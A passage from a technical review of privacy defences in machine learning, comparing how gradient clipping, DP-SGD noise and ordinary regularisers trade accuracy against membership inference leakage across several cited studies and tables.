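Per-core clipping falls between the two. *Unintended Memorization in Large ASR Models, and How to Mitigate It* (Wang, Thakkar and Mathews, 2023) tested it on speech recognition models. Large training runs split each batch across many processor cores, and each core averages the gradients of its records. Per-core clipping caps the size of that average. If each core holds four records and all the gradients in the example point the same way, the outlier supplies 50/53 of its core's gradient. The batch is split across 25 cores, so the outlier's share of the update is about 3.8%. With more records per core, there are fewer cores and the outlier's share is larger.

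Wang and colleagues added canaries to the training data, repeating each one up to 16 times. The canaries were recordings of random words spoken four times faster than normal, so that a model could only transcribe them by memorising them. The researchers compared the model's errors on each canary with its errors on 20,000 similar recordings that were not in the training data. Their exposure score is about 14.3 if the model does better on the canary than on all 20,000, and 1 if the canary ranks in the middle.

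Without clipping, canaries that appeared 16 times almost always reached the maximum exposure in the larger model. With per-record clipping and no noise, exposure was around 1 no matter how many times a canary appeared. Per-core clipping was nearly as effective, but weaker for canaries that appeared many times.

The 600-million-parameter model got 4.00% of words wrong without clipping, 4.09% with per-record clipping and 3.87% with per-core clipping. For the 300-million-parameter model, the figures were 4.44%, 4.95% and 4.57%. Per-record clipping therefore raised the error rate by about half a percentage point for the smaller model and by 0.09 points for the larger one.

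### Attacks on models trained with clipping alone

The clearest test of clipping against membership inference is in *Overconfidence is a Dangerous Thing* (2024), which introduced the HAMP defence. Chen and Pattabiraman trained classifiers on Purchase100 with several clipping norms and noise levels, including no noise. They ran nine attacks, including LiRA, and reported the result of the most successful one.

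| Training | Loss of test accuracy (points) | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | – | 14.37% |
| C = 10, no noise | under 1 | 3.86% |
| C = 1, no noise | 8.2 | 0.67% |

The loose cap removed nearly three quarters of the leakage with almost no loss of accuracy. This is good evidence that clipping can reduce membership inference without much harm to accuracy, but the attack still identifies 3.86% of members, almost 39 times the rate random guessing achieves. If half of the records under test are members, 97% of those the attack flags are members. Clipping therefore makes fewer people identifiable, but the attack is nearly as likely as before to be right about those it flags.

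The loose cap also protected non-members less. Chen and Pattabiraman measured the share of non-members an attacker could identify while mistaking at most one member in a thousand for a non-member. That share fell from 14.62% to 9.36% with C = 10, and to 0.62% with C = 1.

The tight cap protected both groups far better, but few developers would accept a loss of 8.2 points. In the same experiments, HAMP reached a TPR of 0.40% with no loss of accuracy, although it was vulnerable to the later attack that Modi and colleagues reproduced. Liu, Oya and Kerschbaum also found that DP-SGD gave its best trade-off between accuracy and leakage with no noise.

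Results for language models are more mixed. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) fine-tuned four small models, meaning they trained existing models further on new data. They planted 800 email addresses and phone numbers in that data, each between one and 50 times, and tested whether the model would output each one when given the text that came before it. They also ran a membership inference attack and measured its AUC, the probability that it scores a random member above a random non-member (0.5 is guessing).

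The table shows each result without clipping and then with per-record clipping at C = 1 and no noise. Accuracy is measured on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another.

| Model | MNLI accuracy | Attack AUC | Secrets extracted, 10 copies | Secrets extracted, 50 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 78.8% → 80.7% | 0.63 → 0.56 | 64.4% → 2.2% | 100% → 100% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 86.5% → 86.3% | 0.74 → 0.71 | 88.1% → 40.8% | 100% → 100% |
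| Gemma-3-1B | 74.6% → 78.3% | 0.51 → 0.53 | 1.1% → 0.3% | 61.7% → 83.3% |
| VaultGemma-1B | 54.1% → 63.9% | 0.70 → 0.66 | 0% → 0% | 45.8% → 45.0% |

Clipping did not hurt accuracy here, and it improved it for three of the models. It made secrets with ten copies much harder to extract from the first two models, but it failed at 50 copies and did little against membership inference. The failure at 50 copies is to be expected, because clipping limits each record separately. Each copy can contribute a gradient of length up to C, and the gradients all point in the same direction. A hospital whose patients appear in many records has the same problem.

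### What clipping costs

Clipping shortens some gradients and not others, so the average of the clipped gradients can point in a different direction from the true average. This error is called clipping bias. For example, suppose a model is a single number x, fitted to three records with values 0, 0 and 9 by minimising half the squared error. The three gradients are x, x and x − 9. They sum to zero at x = 3, the mean of the records, so ordinary training ends there. With gradients clipped to a maximum length of C = 1, they sum to zero at x = 0.5 instead, because the first two are 0.5 each and the third is clipped from −8.5 to −1.

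Clipping has made the model more private. Without the third record, x would be 0 in both cases, so that record moves the ordinary model by 3 and the clipped model by only 0.5. If its value were 900, it would move the ordinary model by 300 and the clipped model still by 0.5. If the 9 is a typing error, 0.5 is a better answer than 3 because clipping has prevented overfitting, but if it is a genuine, rare case, clipping has removed most of its effect on the model.

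*Understanding Gradient Clipping in Private SGD* (2020) gives similar examples of clipping bias stopping training from reaching the best solution, but it notes that DP-SGD often works well in practice even with a small clipping threshold C. *Revisiting Gradient Clipping* (2023) proves that an error of order min(v, v²/C²) remains however small the learning rate is, where v is the variance of the gradients. Once C² is larger than v, doubling C divides this error by four.

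How much clipping changes the direction of the average gradient depends on how much the records' gradients differ. *Inference and Interference* (Watson, Gan and colleagues, 2023) defines R as the variance of the records' gradients divided by the squared length of their average. It proves that if every gradient is longer than the clipping threshold C, the clipped average has a component of at least C(1 − R/2) in the true direction. At R = 0.5 the component is at least 0.75C, so the model still moves mostly in the right direction. At R = 2 or more the bound is zero or negative, so it doesn't guarantee any progress. R tends to be large late in training, when the model has learned the common patterns and the average gradient is short, but some individual gradients are still long.

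Watson and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 with a clipping threshold of C = 1 and no noise, and its test accuracy was well below that of ordinary SGD. Gradients grew after the first few passes through the data, so clipping cut off more and more of them and slowed training. When they switched between SGD and DP-SGD partway through training, the final loss depended mostly on which method they used second. Most of the damage therefore happens late in training, which is also when networks memorise unusual records.

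Findings differ on whether the bias grows or shrinks during training. *DP-SGD with weight clipping* (2023) found that it grew as the model converged on two datasets, until the model settled away from the true optimum. *Mitigating Membership Inference in Intermediate Representations with Differentially Private Training* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that it shrank on four image datasets, and attributed this to gradients getting shorter as the model improves. Both are possible, since the outcome depends on whether a model ends up fitting its difficult records.

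It is also unclear why C = 1 hurt the network of Watson and colleagues but not the language models of Noor and colleagues, though the optimiser is one likely reason. Watson and colleagues used plain SGD and compared the methods at the same learning rate, so clipping made the steps shorter. Noor and colleagues used AdamW, which rescales each step by the recent size of the gradients and so makes up for much of the lost length. Clipping can even improve training. In *Robust and Fast Training via Per-Sample Clipping*, Nobile and Grohs (2026) trained an image classifier on CIFAR-100 with a form of per-record clipping and no noise, and it did better than with ordinary SGD or whole-batch clipping. Their explanation is that a few extreme gradients make an ordinary average erratic. They designed their method to improve training, not privacy, and its cap is looser for records that come later in the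 batch.

Clipping reduces accuracy more for some classes than for others. *On Optimal Hyperparameters for Differentially Private Deep Transfer Learning* (2025) fine-tuned an image model with DP-SGD on SUN397, a set of photographs of 397 kinds of scene. A small clipping threshold C removed the largest share of the gradient from the hardest classes, and a larger C improved accuracy on them. Hard classes produce long gradients, as do wrong labels, and clipping shortens both. An average accuracy drop of one point could therefore include a much larger drop for patients with a rare disease.

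### Caps that change during training or between layers

Adaptive clipping changes C during training, typically so that a chosen share of the gradients is shorter than C, which keeps the cap from becoming too loose as a fixed one can. In the example where the typical gradients had shrunk to 0.01, an adaptive cap would also fall to about 0.01, and the outlier would again supply 1% of the total instead of 50%. But it would also cut the gradients of hard classes to 0.01 just when the model had learned the easy ones. *Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Learning through Bounded Adaptive Clipping* (2025) therefore sets a lower limit on C to reduce the harm to disadvantaged groups.

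Another approach, called Auto-S or NSGD, removes the need to choose C by replacing each gradient g with g/(‖g‖ + r), where r is a small constant. Every gradient much longer than r then has a length of about 1, so the method shortens long gradients and lengthens short ones. Meng and colleagues found that this produced somewhat more clipping bias than a fixed cap, though the bias was of the same order of magnitude.

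The gains in accuracy from adapting C may be small. *When Gradient Clipping Becomes a Control Mechanism for Differential Privacy* (2026) proposes a controller that adjusts C during private training and argues that this makes the result less sensitive to the starting value. But in its comparison, fixing C at 0.25, 0.5 and 2 gave accuracies of 94.8%, 94.1% and 94.2%, so the worst of these choices was less than one percentage point below the best.

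Meng and colleagues vary the protection between the layers of a network instead. They consider services that return a model's intermediate representations, which are the outputs of its hidden layers, so that customers can build on them. Deeper layers usually reveal more about membership. Their method works as follows:

1. The developer trains a shadow model on public data and attacks each of its layers, to estimate which ones leak most.
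2. During private training, the developer computes each record's gradient and finds the length it would have after ordinary clipping.
3. The developer divides that length between the layers, giving less to those that leak most.
4. The developer adds the same amount of noise to every layer, as in ordinary DP-SGD.

A record's total gradient is still no longer than C, so the privacy guarantee doesn't change. But the noise hides each record's contribution better in the leaky layers, because the contributions there are smaller.

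The table gives the accuracy of the attack on the most exposed layer, at ε = 8. Random guessing would give 50%.

| Dataset | Ordinary SGD | DP-SGD | Layer-wise method |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 73.1% | 69.8% | 67.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 66.1% | 64.7% | 61.8% |
| CelebA (faces) | 72.4% | 68.5% | 65.6% |

Test accuracy stayed within two points of the best competing method. The method improves on DP-SGD by two to three points, partly by protecting the early layers less. On CelebA, attack accuracy on the first layer rose from 57.1% to 60.6%. The comparison also uses average attack accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the method protects the few records that an attacker can identify with confidence.

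## What the added noise does

Clipping limits how much one record can change the model in a single step, but a record that appears often enough still has a detectable effect. The noise that DP-SGD adds after clipping can hide that effect. It also disrupts everything else the model learns, so how much accuracy is lost depends on the size of the noise relative to the clipped gradients.

### How noise hides a record but not a pattern

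With σ = C = 1 and a batch size B of 256, the noise on each parameter of the averaged gradient has a standard deviation of σC/B = 0.0039, and one record can move the average by at most the same amount. If all the records share a pattern that moves the average gradient by 0.1 in the same direction at every step, its contributions add up to 100 over 1,000 steps. The noise in that direction varies in sign and mostly cancels, so its total grows only with the square root of the number of steps, reaching about 0.0039 × √1,000 = 0.12, which hardly affects the pattern.

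A single record has a much smaller effect. If there are 50,000 training records, each one enters about five of the 1,000 batches and pushes by at most 0.0039 each time, so its total push is at most 0.02, a sixth of the noise. In general, the ratio of a record's largest possible push to the noise is q√T/σ, where q is the probability that a record enters a batch and T is the number of steps. Longer training therefore makes a record easier to detect, and after 10,000 steps the ratio in this example is 0.5.

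The same calculation shows that noise can also hide useful patterns that few records share. A pattern shared by 50 records contributes up to 1.0, well above noise of 0.12, but one shared by five records contributes at most 0.1. The noise can therefore hide the symptoms of a disease that five patients have along with the quirks of a single patient.

This also suggests why a small amount of noise can defeat attacks when the guarantee is vacuous. With σ = 0.1, a record whose gradient has length C stands out by ten standard deviations at each step it enters. The calculated ε is enormous because it covers an attacker who sees all of these steps. In the total over all 1,000 steps, which is closer to what the finished model reveals, the same record stands out by only 1.6 standard deviations. Detection is harder still because a real attacker usually doesn't know which direction to look in, and many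 records have gradients much shorter than C. This calculation is only a sketch, because in real training each gradient depends on all the steps before it.

### The total size of the noise

A model with d parameters receives noise in d directions at once, and its total length is about

σC√d / B

For a model with 1,000,000 parameters and σ = C = 1, the length of the noise in the averaged gradient is about 1,000/256 ≈ 3.9 at a batch size of 256, and 1,000/4,096 ≈ 0.24 at a batch size of 4,096. The average of the clipped gradients can't be longer than C = 1, so the noise is at least about 3.9 times as long as the signal at the smaller batch size and can be about a quarter as long at the larger one. If the records' gradients point in different directions, as they tend to late in training, their average is shorter than 1 and the noise is larger relative to it, because the noise stays the same size.

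A model can still learn when the noise is longer than the signal, because only a tiny part of the noise points in any one direction. The noise does harm because moving in most directions raises the loss. Watson and colleagues compared pairs of networks they had trained on CIFAR-10 from a shared starting point. Moving the 15 units from one network to the other in a straight line hardly changed the loss, but moving 15 units from the first network in any of 100 random directions raised it steeply. The good solutions form something like the floor of a narrow valley, and random noise nearly always pushes the model up the sides.

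### A task where noise improves accuracy

Noise usually lowers accuracy, but Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Towards Understanding Generalization in DP-GD* that adding noise can raise accuracy. In their two-class task, each record has two parts. One part is a signal, a fixed pattern μ for one class and −μ for the other. The other is random background that is unrelated to the class and differs from record to record. In a photograph of a car, the wheels might be the signal and the street the background.

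The network has two layers. Each filter multiplies its weights with both parts of the record and passes the result, z, through a function whose slope is 1 above a threshold κ and (z/κ)^(q−1) below it, where q is at least 3. With q = 3 and z at a tenth of κ, the slope is 0.01, so the filter learns a hundred times more slowly than it would above the threshold. The weights start small, so every filter learns slowly at first, and whichever part of the data first gets a filter over the threshold has a large advantage.

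All n records push the filters towards the signal, but only one record pushes them towards any given background. The filters can still learn the background first if it is much longer than the signal. Leaving out constants and logarithms, this happens when (background length / signal length)^q is greater than n. With 1,000 records and q = 3, the background has to be more than ten times as long as the signal.

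Shi and colleagues prove two main results:

- **Ordinary gradient descent.** When the background wins, the training loss can fall as close to zero as one likes, but the test loss never falls below 0.1. Once the network has memorised the backgrounds, it gets at least 11% of new records wrong.
- **Noisy gradient descent.** With suitable noise, and if training stops early enough, the network gets at most 1% of new records wrong.

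Ordinary gradient descent has a test loss of at least 0.1 at every step, so stopping it early would not help. The added noise helps by randomly changing the weights until some filter's response to the signal crosses the threshold. That response then grows quickly, because every record moves the weights in the same direction. Training has to stop before too much noise accumulates.

They also simulated the task with 1,000 records and a signal of length 1:

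| Length of background | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, noisy |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 13.4 | 95% | 100% |
| 22.4 | 75% | 95% |

This proves that privacy noise doesn't always reduce accuracy, but it is weak evidence about ordinary networks. Shi and colleagues chose the task to show that such cases exist, and the benefit appears only in a narrow range of signal strengths. The background has to be more than about n^(1/q) times as long as the signal, but less than √n divided by a large constant. With 1,000 records and q = 3, the lower limit is about 10 and the upper limit is about 32 divided by that constant. Both methods do well with a stronger signal and badly with a weaker one. The benefit also depends on the flat start of the filters' function. The more common ReLU function has a slope of 1 for every positive input, so there is no slow start for noise to overcome.

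The proof also leaves out clipping. It can still give a privacy guarantee because no record in the constructed data has an extreme gradient, but this can't be guaranteed for hospital records. The guarantee in the simulations would be weak anyway, since the paper's formula gives ε ≈ 42 for the longest background after 100 steps with δ = 10⁻⁵. Shi and colleagues measured accuracy but did not test leakage with a membership inference attack.

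Ding, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Private Learning From Feature Perspective*, reach a less encouraging conclusion about almost the same data and a similar network, again without clipping. Ordinary training learns the signal if SNR^q · n is large enough, where SNR is the length of the signal divided by the length of the background. Noisy training also needs SNR · nε to be large enough, so a stricter ε requires a clearer signal. If ordinary training memorises the backgrounds, noisy training does so as well unless ε is very small. With 1,000 records, q = 3 and a background 20 times as long as the signal, noisy training memorises the backgrounds at any ε above about 0.4, ignoring constants.

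The two results probably differ because the networks and training schedules differ. The function that Ding and colleagues use has no threshold above which its slope stays constant, so noise can't release a filter in the same way. Shi and colleagues' result also requires large learning steps and early stopping. Noise can therefore improve accuracy in some settings, but there is no general reason to expect it to.

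### Small amounts of noise on CIFAR-10

An early and influential experiment appears in an appendix to the LiRA paper by Carlini and colleagues. They trained standard convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with three clipping norms and three noise multipliers, and measured test accuracy:

| Noise multiplier | C = 10 | C = 5 | C = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0 | 84.0% | 78.5% | 61.3% |
| σ = 0.2 | 73.9% | 77.1% | 62.8% |
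| σ = 0.8 | 36.9% | 43.3% | 61.3% |

The undefended model reached 92%, but it was a ResNet, a stronger type of network, so the difference overstates the accuracy lost to DP-SGD. The row with σ = 0 is a better baseline for the effect of noise alone.

The amount of noise depends on σC, which explains most of the results in the table. At C = 10, raising σ from 0 to 0.8 more than halved accuracy. At C = 1 the same change had no effect, because the noise was ten times smaller and clipping had already lowered accuracy. Noise with σ = 0.2 lowered accuracy by 10 points at C = 10 and by 1.4 points at C = 5, but raised it by 1.5 points at C = 1, which could be mild regularisation or variation between runs.

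Clipping alone made LiRA considerably weaker. At the larger clipping norms, adding a very small amount of noise reduced the attack to chance, although the provable ε was very large. Carlini and colleagues concluded that such training is an effective defence against LiRA. If so, a developer could get strong practical protection by giving up 1.4 points of accuracy beyond those lost to clipping.

There are two reasons for caution. First, Carlini and colleagues also found that, among CIFAR-10 models trained without privacy, the more accurate ones were easier to attack, so a network with 77% accuracy would probably leak less than one with 92%, whatever the reason for its lower accuracy. Second, they ran the attack on ordinary records from the dataset, and a chance-level result across all of them can hide a few that remain exposed.

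### More noise, more datasets and other attacks

*Exponential-Family Membership Inference* (Brännvall, 2026) repeated this kind of test with newer attacks and a wider range of noise. The experiments used C = 10 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Purchase100 and Location, a table of places people have visited. For each setting, Brännvall trained 64 shadow models with the same defence as the target, so that the attacker was not at a disadvantage.

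Each cell in the table gives test accuracy, followed by the best attack's true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate. Random guessing would find 1% of members at that false positive rate.

| Dataset | Baseline | σ = 0.01 | σ = 0.1 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 76.1%, 15.6% | 71.6%, 4.9% | 71.2%, 3.8% | 54.1%, 1.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 40.0%, 9.3% | 27.7%, 2.8% | 26.4%, 2.4% | 9.0%, 1.2% |
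| Location | 66.4%, 15.3% | 64.6%, 8.4% | 55.8%, 3.6% | 7.1%, 1.5% |
| Purchase100 | 89.6%, 2.1% | 87.3%, 1.7% | 86.4%, 1.6% | 77.3%, 1.2% |

At σ = 0.01 the provable ε was above 100,000 on every dataset, and at σ = 0.1 it was above 1,000. Leakage still fell substantially. On CIFAR-10, the best attack found 15.6% of members at the baseline and 4.9% at σ = 0.01, while accuracy fell by 4.5 points. On CIFAR-100, a similar reduction in leakage came with a loss of 12.3 points, almost a third of the model's accuracy.

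At σ = 1, ε was between 5.7 and 8.9 and the attacks did little better than guessing. The guarantee at those values of ε would still allow an attack to find more than 99% of members at this false positive rate, so it doesn't explain why the attacks did so poorly. The models were also much less accurate, with the Location classifier falling from 66.4% to 7.1%, so they had little to leak.

It is unclear how much of the first drop comes from noise. Brännvall says that only σ varies between the settings for a dataset, which would mean that the baseline also clips. But on both image datasets, nearly all the change happens between the baseline and σ = 0.01, and ten times as much noise makes little further difference. For a million parameters and a batch of 1,024, the noise at σ = 0.01 would have a length of about 0.1, compared with a clipping norm of 10. Noise that small seems unlikely to cause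 a 12-point drop on CIFAR-100. The results would make more sense if the baseline had no clipping, in which case clipping caused much of the first drop.

The comparison between σ = 0.01 and σ = 0.1 doesn't have this problem, because both settings use clipping. On CIFAR-10, the extra noise reduced the best attack's success from 4.9% to 3.8% and lowered accuracy by 0.4 points. On Location, it reduced the attack's success from 8.4% to 3.6% but lowered accuracy by 8.8 points.

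The noise-free baseline was already less accurate than the ordinary network. Many image networks use batch normalisation, which rescales each record's values using the other records in its batch, so DP-SGD can't clip each record's contribution separately. Brännvall replaced it with group normalisation, which handles each record alone, and changed the batch size and learning rate. Together, these changes lowered accuracy by 12.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 27.5 on CIFAR-100 before any noise was added. The CIFAR-10 model with σ = 0.01 was 4.5 points less accurate than the baseline, and therefore about 17 points less accurate than the ordinary network.

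The best attack also changed as the noise increased. LiRA fits a separate bell curve for each record, which works well when records leave a clear trace. RMIA, a simpler attack, compares the record's loss with its typical loss across all the shadow models and doesn't estimate how much the scores vary. At σ = 1 it had a higher AUC than LiRA on all four datasets, for example 0.526 against 0.509 on CIFAR-10. The differences are small, but they mean that when LiRA does no better than chance, as in the experiment of Carlini and colleagues, other attacks still might, so a developer who tests a noisy model should try both.

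### Why clipping makes noise harder to undo

Clipping and noise together reduce accuracy more than their separate effects suggest. Watson and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, which has about 11 million parameters, on CIFAR-10. When they added noise with σ = 2.4, the amount DP-SGD needed for ε = 1 in their setup, but did not clip, the network reached the same final accuracy as with ordinary SGD. Clipping alone lowered accuracy, and combining it with noise lowered accuracy further.

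The proposed explanation is that ordinary gradient descent can recover from noise. When noise pushes the model up the side of a valley in the loss, the slope gets steeper, so the larger gradient pulls the model back harder. Clipping caps the gradient's length, which removes this extra pull.

Clipping gradients can slow a model's recovery from noise. Suppose a model has one parameter, x, and its loss is x²/2, so the gradient is x, and noise has pushed x to 20. With a learning rate of 0.1, ordinary gradient descent moves x by 2 in the first step and 1.8 in the next, and brings it below 1 after 29 steps. With the gradient clipped to 1, each step moves x by only 0.1, so it takes 190 steps to reach 1. DP-SGD also adds new noise at every step, so the model may never get back to the minimum.

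Watson and colleagues saw signs of this within five training steps. In a new network, clipping and noise each slowed the fall in training loss, but using both slowed it far more. They repeated the test on a network already trained for ten passes through the data. After five steps, gradients were longest in the runs with clipping, with or without noise. Clipping removes more of a longer gradient, so this lengthening makes the problem worse.

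The same mechanism could explain why combining clipping with noise protects records. A network that can undo the noise can probably also fit an individual record again, because an outlier it no longer fits has a large gradient that strongly affects the update. Clipping limits that effect, so the noise has more time to blur what the network learned about the record. This is a conjecture, because Watson and colleagues did not run membership inference attacks on their networks.

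There is some theoretical support for it. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data*, analyse a two-layer network trained with both clipping and noise. Their data resembles that of Shi and colleagues, except that there can be more than two classes and the backgrounds contain some information about the class. They measure memorisation by how closely a filter lines up with the background of a training record, and prove a lower limit on it that has two parts:

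- Each training step adds an amount proportional to Λ, which is C divided by the typical size of the record's signal and background. If the typical size is 10 and C is 1, Λ is 0.1, and each step adds a tenth as much.
- The noise subtracts an amount proportional to its standard deviation, because random changes to the weights disturb the fine alignment with a particular record.

The first part keeps growing with the number of steps, so DP-SGD slows memorisation but doesn't prevent it. Since this is a lower bound, a smaller value doesn't strictly prove that the network memorises less, but the experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10 agree with the predicted behaviour.

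As with clipping alone, accuracy suffers most on unusual cases. Zhang and colleagues also show that a privately trained network has much higher test error on rare kinds of record than on the data as a whole. To classify these records correctly, a network has to remember details that only a few training records contain, and DP-SGD suppresses those details.

Training fewer parameters can reduce the loss of accuracy. The length of the noise grows with √d, so removing three quarters of the parameters halves it. Watson and colleagues first trained a network without privacy, pruned the smallest weights in each layer, reset the rest to their starting values and trained again with DP-SGD at ε = 1. Test accuracy improved by around 23%. Pruning also reduced the damage from clipping, even in runs without noise.

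Using the private data to choose which weights to remove breaks the privacy guarantee, because the choice can reveal something about the records. But pruning still helped when the weights were chosen using a different dataset, CIFAR-100. A developer with similar public data could therefore prune the network without weakening the guarantee.

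## Accuracy and leakage compared with ordinary regularisers

Clipping and noise both reduce leakage, and both usually reduce accuracy somewhat. Developers can also keep a model from fitting the particulars of its training data with L2 penalties, dropout and early stopping, which take less computation. If DP-SGD with a vacuous guarantee protects people only because it regularises, there is little reason to use it unless it beats these methods. Jebreel and colleagues argue that it doesn't. They say ordinary methods preserve accuracy better than differential privacy does, and sometimes improve it, but provide no privacy guarantee.

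Each method has an adjustable strength, and more dropout or more noise tends to lower both leakage and accuracy, so each method gives a range of possible models. Liu and colleagues use a sensible rule for comparing methods, under which one beats another if it leaks less without being less accurate, or is more accurate without leaking more. If a regularised model has 88% accuracy and some leakage, and a private one has 61% accuracy and almost none, neither beats the other under this rule.

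### Five comparisons

Five studies attacked both models trained with DP-SGD and models trained with ordinary regularisers. Kaya, Hong and Dumitraş (2020), in *On the Effectiveness of Regularization Against Membership Inference Attacks*, tried eight regularisers on three small-image datasets. Liu and colleagues (2021) took a large network pre-trained on ImageNet, a public collection of photographs, and trained it further on CIFAR images. Blanco-Justicia, Sánchez and colleagues (2022), in *A Critical Review on the Use (and Misuse) of Differential Privacy*, and Lomurno and Matteucci (2022), in *On the utility and protection of optimization with differential privacy*, tested dropout and L2 penalties on small networks. Khalil and colleagues (2025) also tested early stopping. The papers by Khalil and colleagues and by Blanco-Justicia and colleagues share authors with the work of Jebreel and colleagues,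 and the other three groups are separate.

The table shows the accuracy and leakage of the undefended models. Leakage is measured as the attacker's advantage, except that Lomurno and Matteucci report the attack's AUC, where 0.5 means random guessing.

| Study | Data | Model | Test accuracy | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaya and colleagues | Fashion-MNIST (clothes) | 4-layer convolutional | 92.6% | 0.096 |
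| | CIFAR-10 | 7-layer convolutional | 81.9% | 0.358 |
| | CIFAR-100 | 9-layer convolutional | 57.3% | 0.689 |
| Liu and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | pre-trained ResNet50 | 81% | at most 0.28 |
| Blanco-Justicia and colleagues | Adult (census records) | small fully connected | 84.4% | 0.131 |
| | MNIST | shallow convolutional | 98.1% | 0.577 |
| | CIFAR-10 | small convolutional | 67.4% | 0.642 |
| | CIFAR-10 | pre-trained features | 85.2% | 0.467 |
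| Lomurno and Matteucci | CIFAR-10 | small convolutional | 66.4% | AUC 0.689 |
| | MNIST | small convolutional | 99.2% | AUC 0.738 |
| | Fashion-MNIST | small convolutional | 90.0% | AUC 0.642 |
| Khalil and colleagues | Purchase100 | fully connected | 87.5% | 0.139 |
| | CIFAR-10 | DenseNet | 87.9% | 0.221 |

All five relied on simple attacks. Kaya et al. and Liu et al. used the loss threshold attack of Yeom et al. and an attack that trains a small classifier to recognise members from the model's outputs. Lomurno and Matteucci used a software tool to choose the better of a threshold attack and an attack with one shadow model. Khalil et al. used the two threshold attacks described earlier.

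Blanco-Justicia and colleagues ran a range of attacks on all the records, on each class separately, and on the records the model got right or wrong, then reported the largest advantage they found. This explains how their MNIST network can have an advantage of 0.577 with a train-test gap of only 1.8 points. The figure may well come from the misclassified images, which number about 84 in the training set and 192 in the test set. Their advantages are therefore not comparable with those of the other studies.

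### Networks trained from scratch

When a network starts from random parameters, DP-SGD usually performs much worse than ordinary regularisers. The middle column below shows this for the CIFAR-10 network of Blanco-Justicia and colleagues. The last column shows their results on the same images when they froze the lower layers of a network pre-trained on ImageNet and trained only a small classifier on top. Each cell gives test accuracy, then membership inference advantage.

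| Training | CIFAR-10 from scratch | CIFAR-10, pre-trained features |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 67.4%, 0.642 | 85.2%, 0.467 |
| Dropout 25% | 73.4%, 0.596 | 86.1%, 0.275 |
| Dropout 50% | 73.7%, 0.227 | 84.1%, 0.120 |
| Dropout 25% and L2 | 71.8%, 0.099 | 84.3%, 0.132 |
| Dropout 75% | 48.0%, 0.132 | 77.9%, 0.135 |
| DP-SGD, ε ≈ 483 | 49.9%, 0.10 | 83.8%, 0.128 |
| DP-SGD, ε = 8 | 44.0%, 0.09 | 81.7%, 0.128 |
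| DP-SGD, ε = 1 | 37.8%, 0.10 | 79.1%, 0.160 |

Dropout with an L2 penalty cut the membership inference advantage from 0.642 to 0.099 and raised accuracy by more than four points. DP-SGD cut the advantage just as far, but its accuracy stayed below 50% even at ε ≈ 483, which is too large to give a meaningful privacy guarantee.

The regularisers could improve both figures because the undefended network had overfitted heavily, classifying 98.4% of its training images correctly but only 67.4% of new ones. DP-SGD at ε ≈ 483 also nearly closed the gap, with 51.1% on training images and 49.9% on new ones, but it did so by learning much less.

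Lomurno and Matteucci got much the same result with a similar network. On CIFAR-10, dropout raised accuracy from 66.4% to 69.2% and lowered the AUC from 0.689 to 0.571. DP-SGD at ε = 8 lowered the AUC further, to 0.536, but accuracy fell to 53.6%. On MNIST, dropout with an L2 penalty was better on both counts, with 99.4% accuracy and an AUC of 0.555, compared with 96.8% and 0.583 for DP-SGD. On Fashion-MNIST, the dropout and DP-SGD models leaked about equally (AUCs of 0.552 and 0.549), but the dropout model was six points more accurate.

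Khalil and colleagues started from better networks, so their regularisers had less overfitting to remove. The DP-SGD runs had ε = 2.38 on Purchase100 and ε = 4.95 on CIFAR-10.

| Training | Purchase100 | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 87.5%, 0.139 | 87.9%, 0.221 |
| Early stopping | 89.6%, 0.104 | 87.9%, 0.220 |
| L2 = 0.0005 | 89.3%, 0.073 | 91.5%, 0.191 |
| L2 = 0.001 | 88.4%, 0.049 | 89.6%, 0.205 |
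| L2 = 0.005 | 76.2%, 0.017 | 59.7%, 0.008 |
| L2 = 0.0005, dropout 25% | 87.1%, 0.037 | 91.8%, 0.154 |
| L2 = 0.0005, dropout 50% | 84.5%, 0.025 | 84.9%, 0.075 |
| DP-SGD | 61.2%, 0.007 | 59.6%, 0.005 |

On Purchase100, a moderate L2 penalty of 0.001 removed about two thirds of the membership inference advantage and slightly improved accuracy. DP-SGD removed nearly all of the advantage but lowered accuracy by 26 points. Few developers would choose the DP-SGD model unless they needed its formal privacy guarantee.

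The regularisers did less well on CIFAR-10. The best of them improved accuracy by almost four points but left 70% of the original membership inference advantage. Early stopping did not improve privacy, because the network had already fitted 99.97% of its training images by the time training stopped. Khalil and colleagues reduced the advantage to 0.075 only by accepting accuracy three points below the undefended model's and seven points below the best regularised model's.

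Kaya and colleagues tried DP-SGD only on Fashion-MNIST, an easier task. For each method, they looked for the setting that leaked least while losing at most 5% of the baseline accuracy. With σ = 0.1 and ε ≈ 3,000, DP-SGD lost 4.1% of the accuracy and cut the advantage of the loss threshold attack by 82%. Random cropping, which trains on shifted copies of the images, lost 3.0% of the accuracy and cut the advantage by 91%. Distillation, which trains a second network on the softened predictions of a first, lost 2.9% and cut the advantage by 95%. Two forms of dropout also did better than DP-SGD on both measures. Early stopping did worse on both, losing 4.9% of the accuracy and cutting the advantage by 80%.

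These differences are small in absolute terms, because the attack's advantage was only 0.096 without any defence. It fell to about 0.017 with DP-SGD, 0.009 with random cropping and 0.019 with early stopping. Kaya and colleagues conclude that regularisation is the more practical defence against known attacks, but on this dataset DP-SGD with very weak privacy performed like a mid-range regulariser.

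### Models with the same accuracy

Most of the comparisons above are between an accurate regularised model and an inaccurate private one. A few pairs of models in the tables have nearly the same accuracy, and they also have nearly the same leakage.

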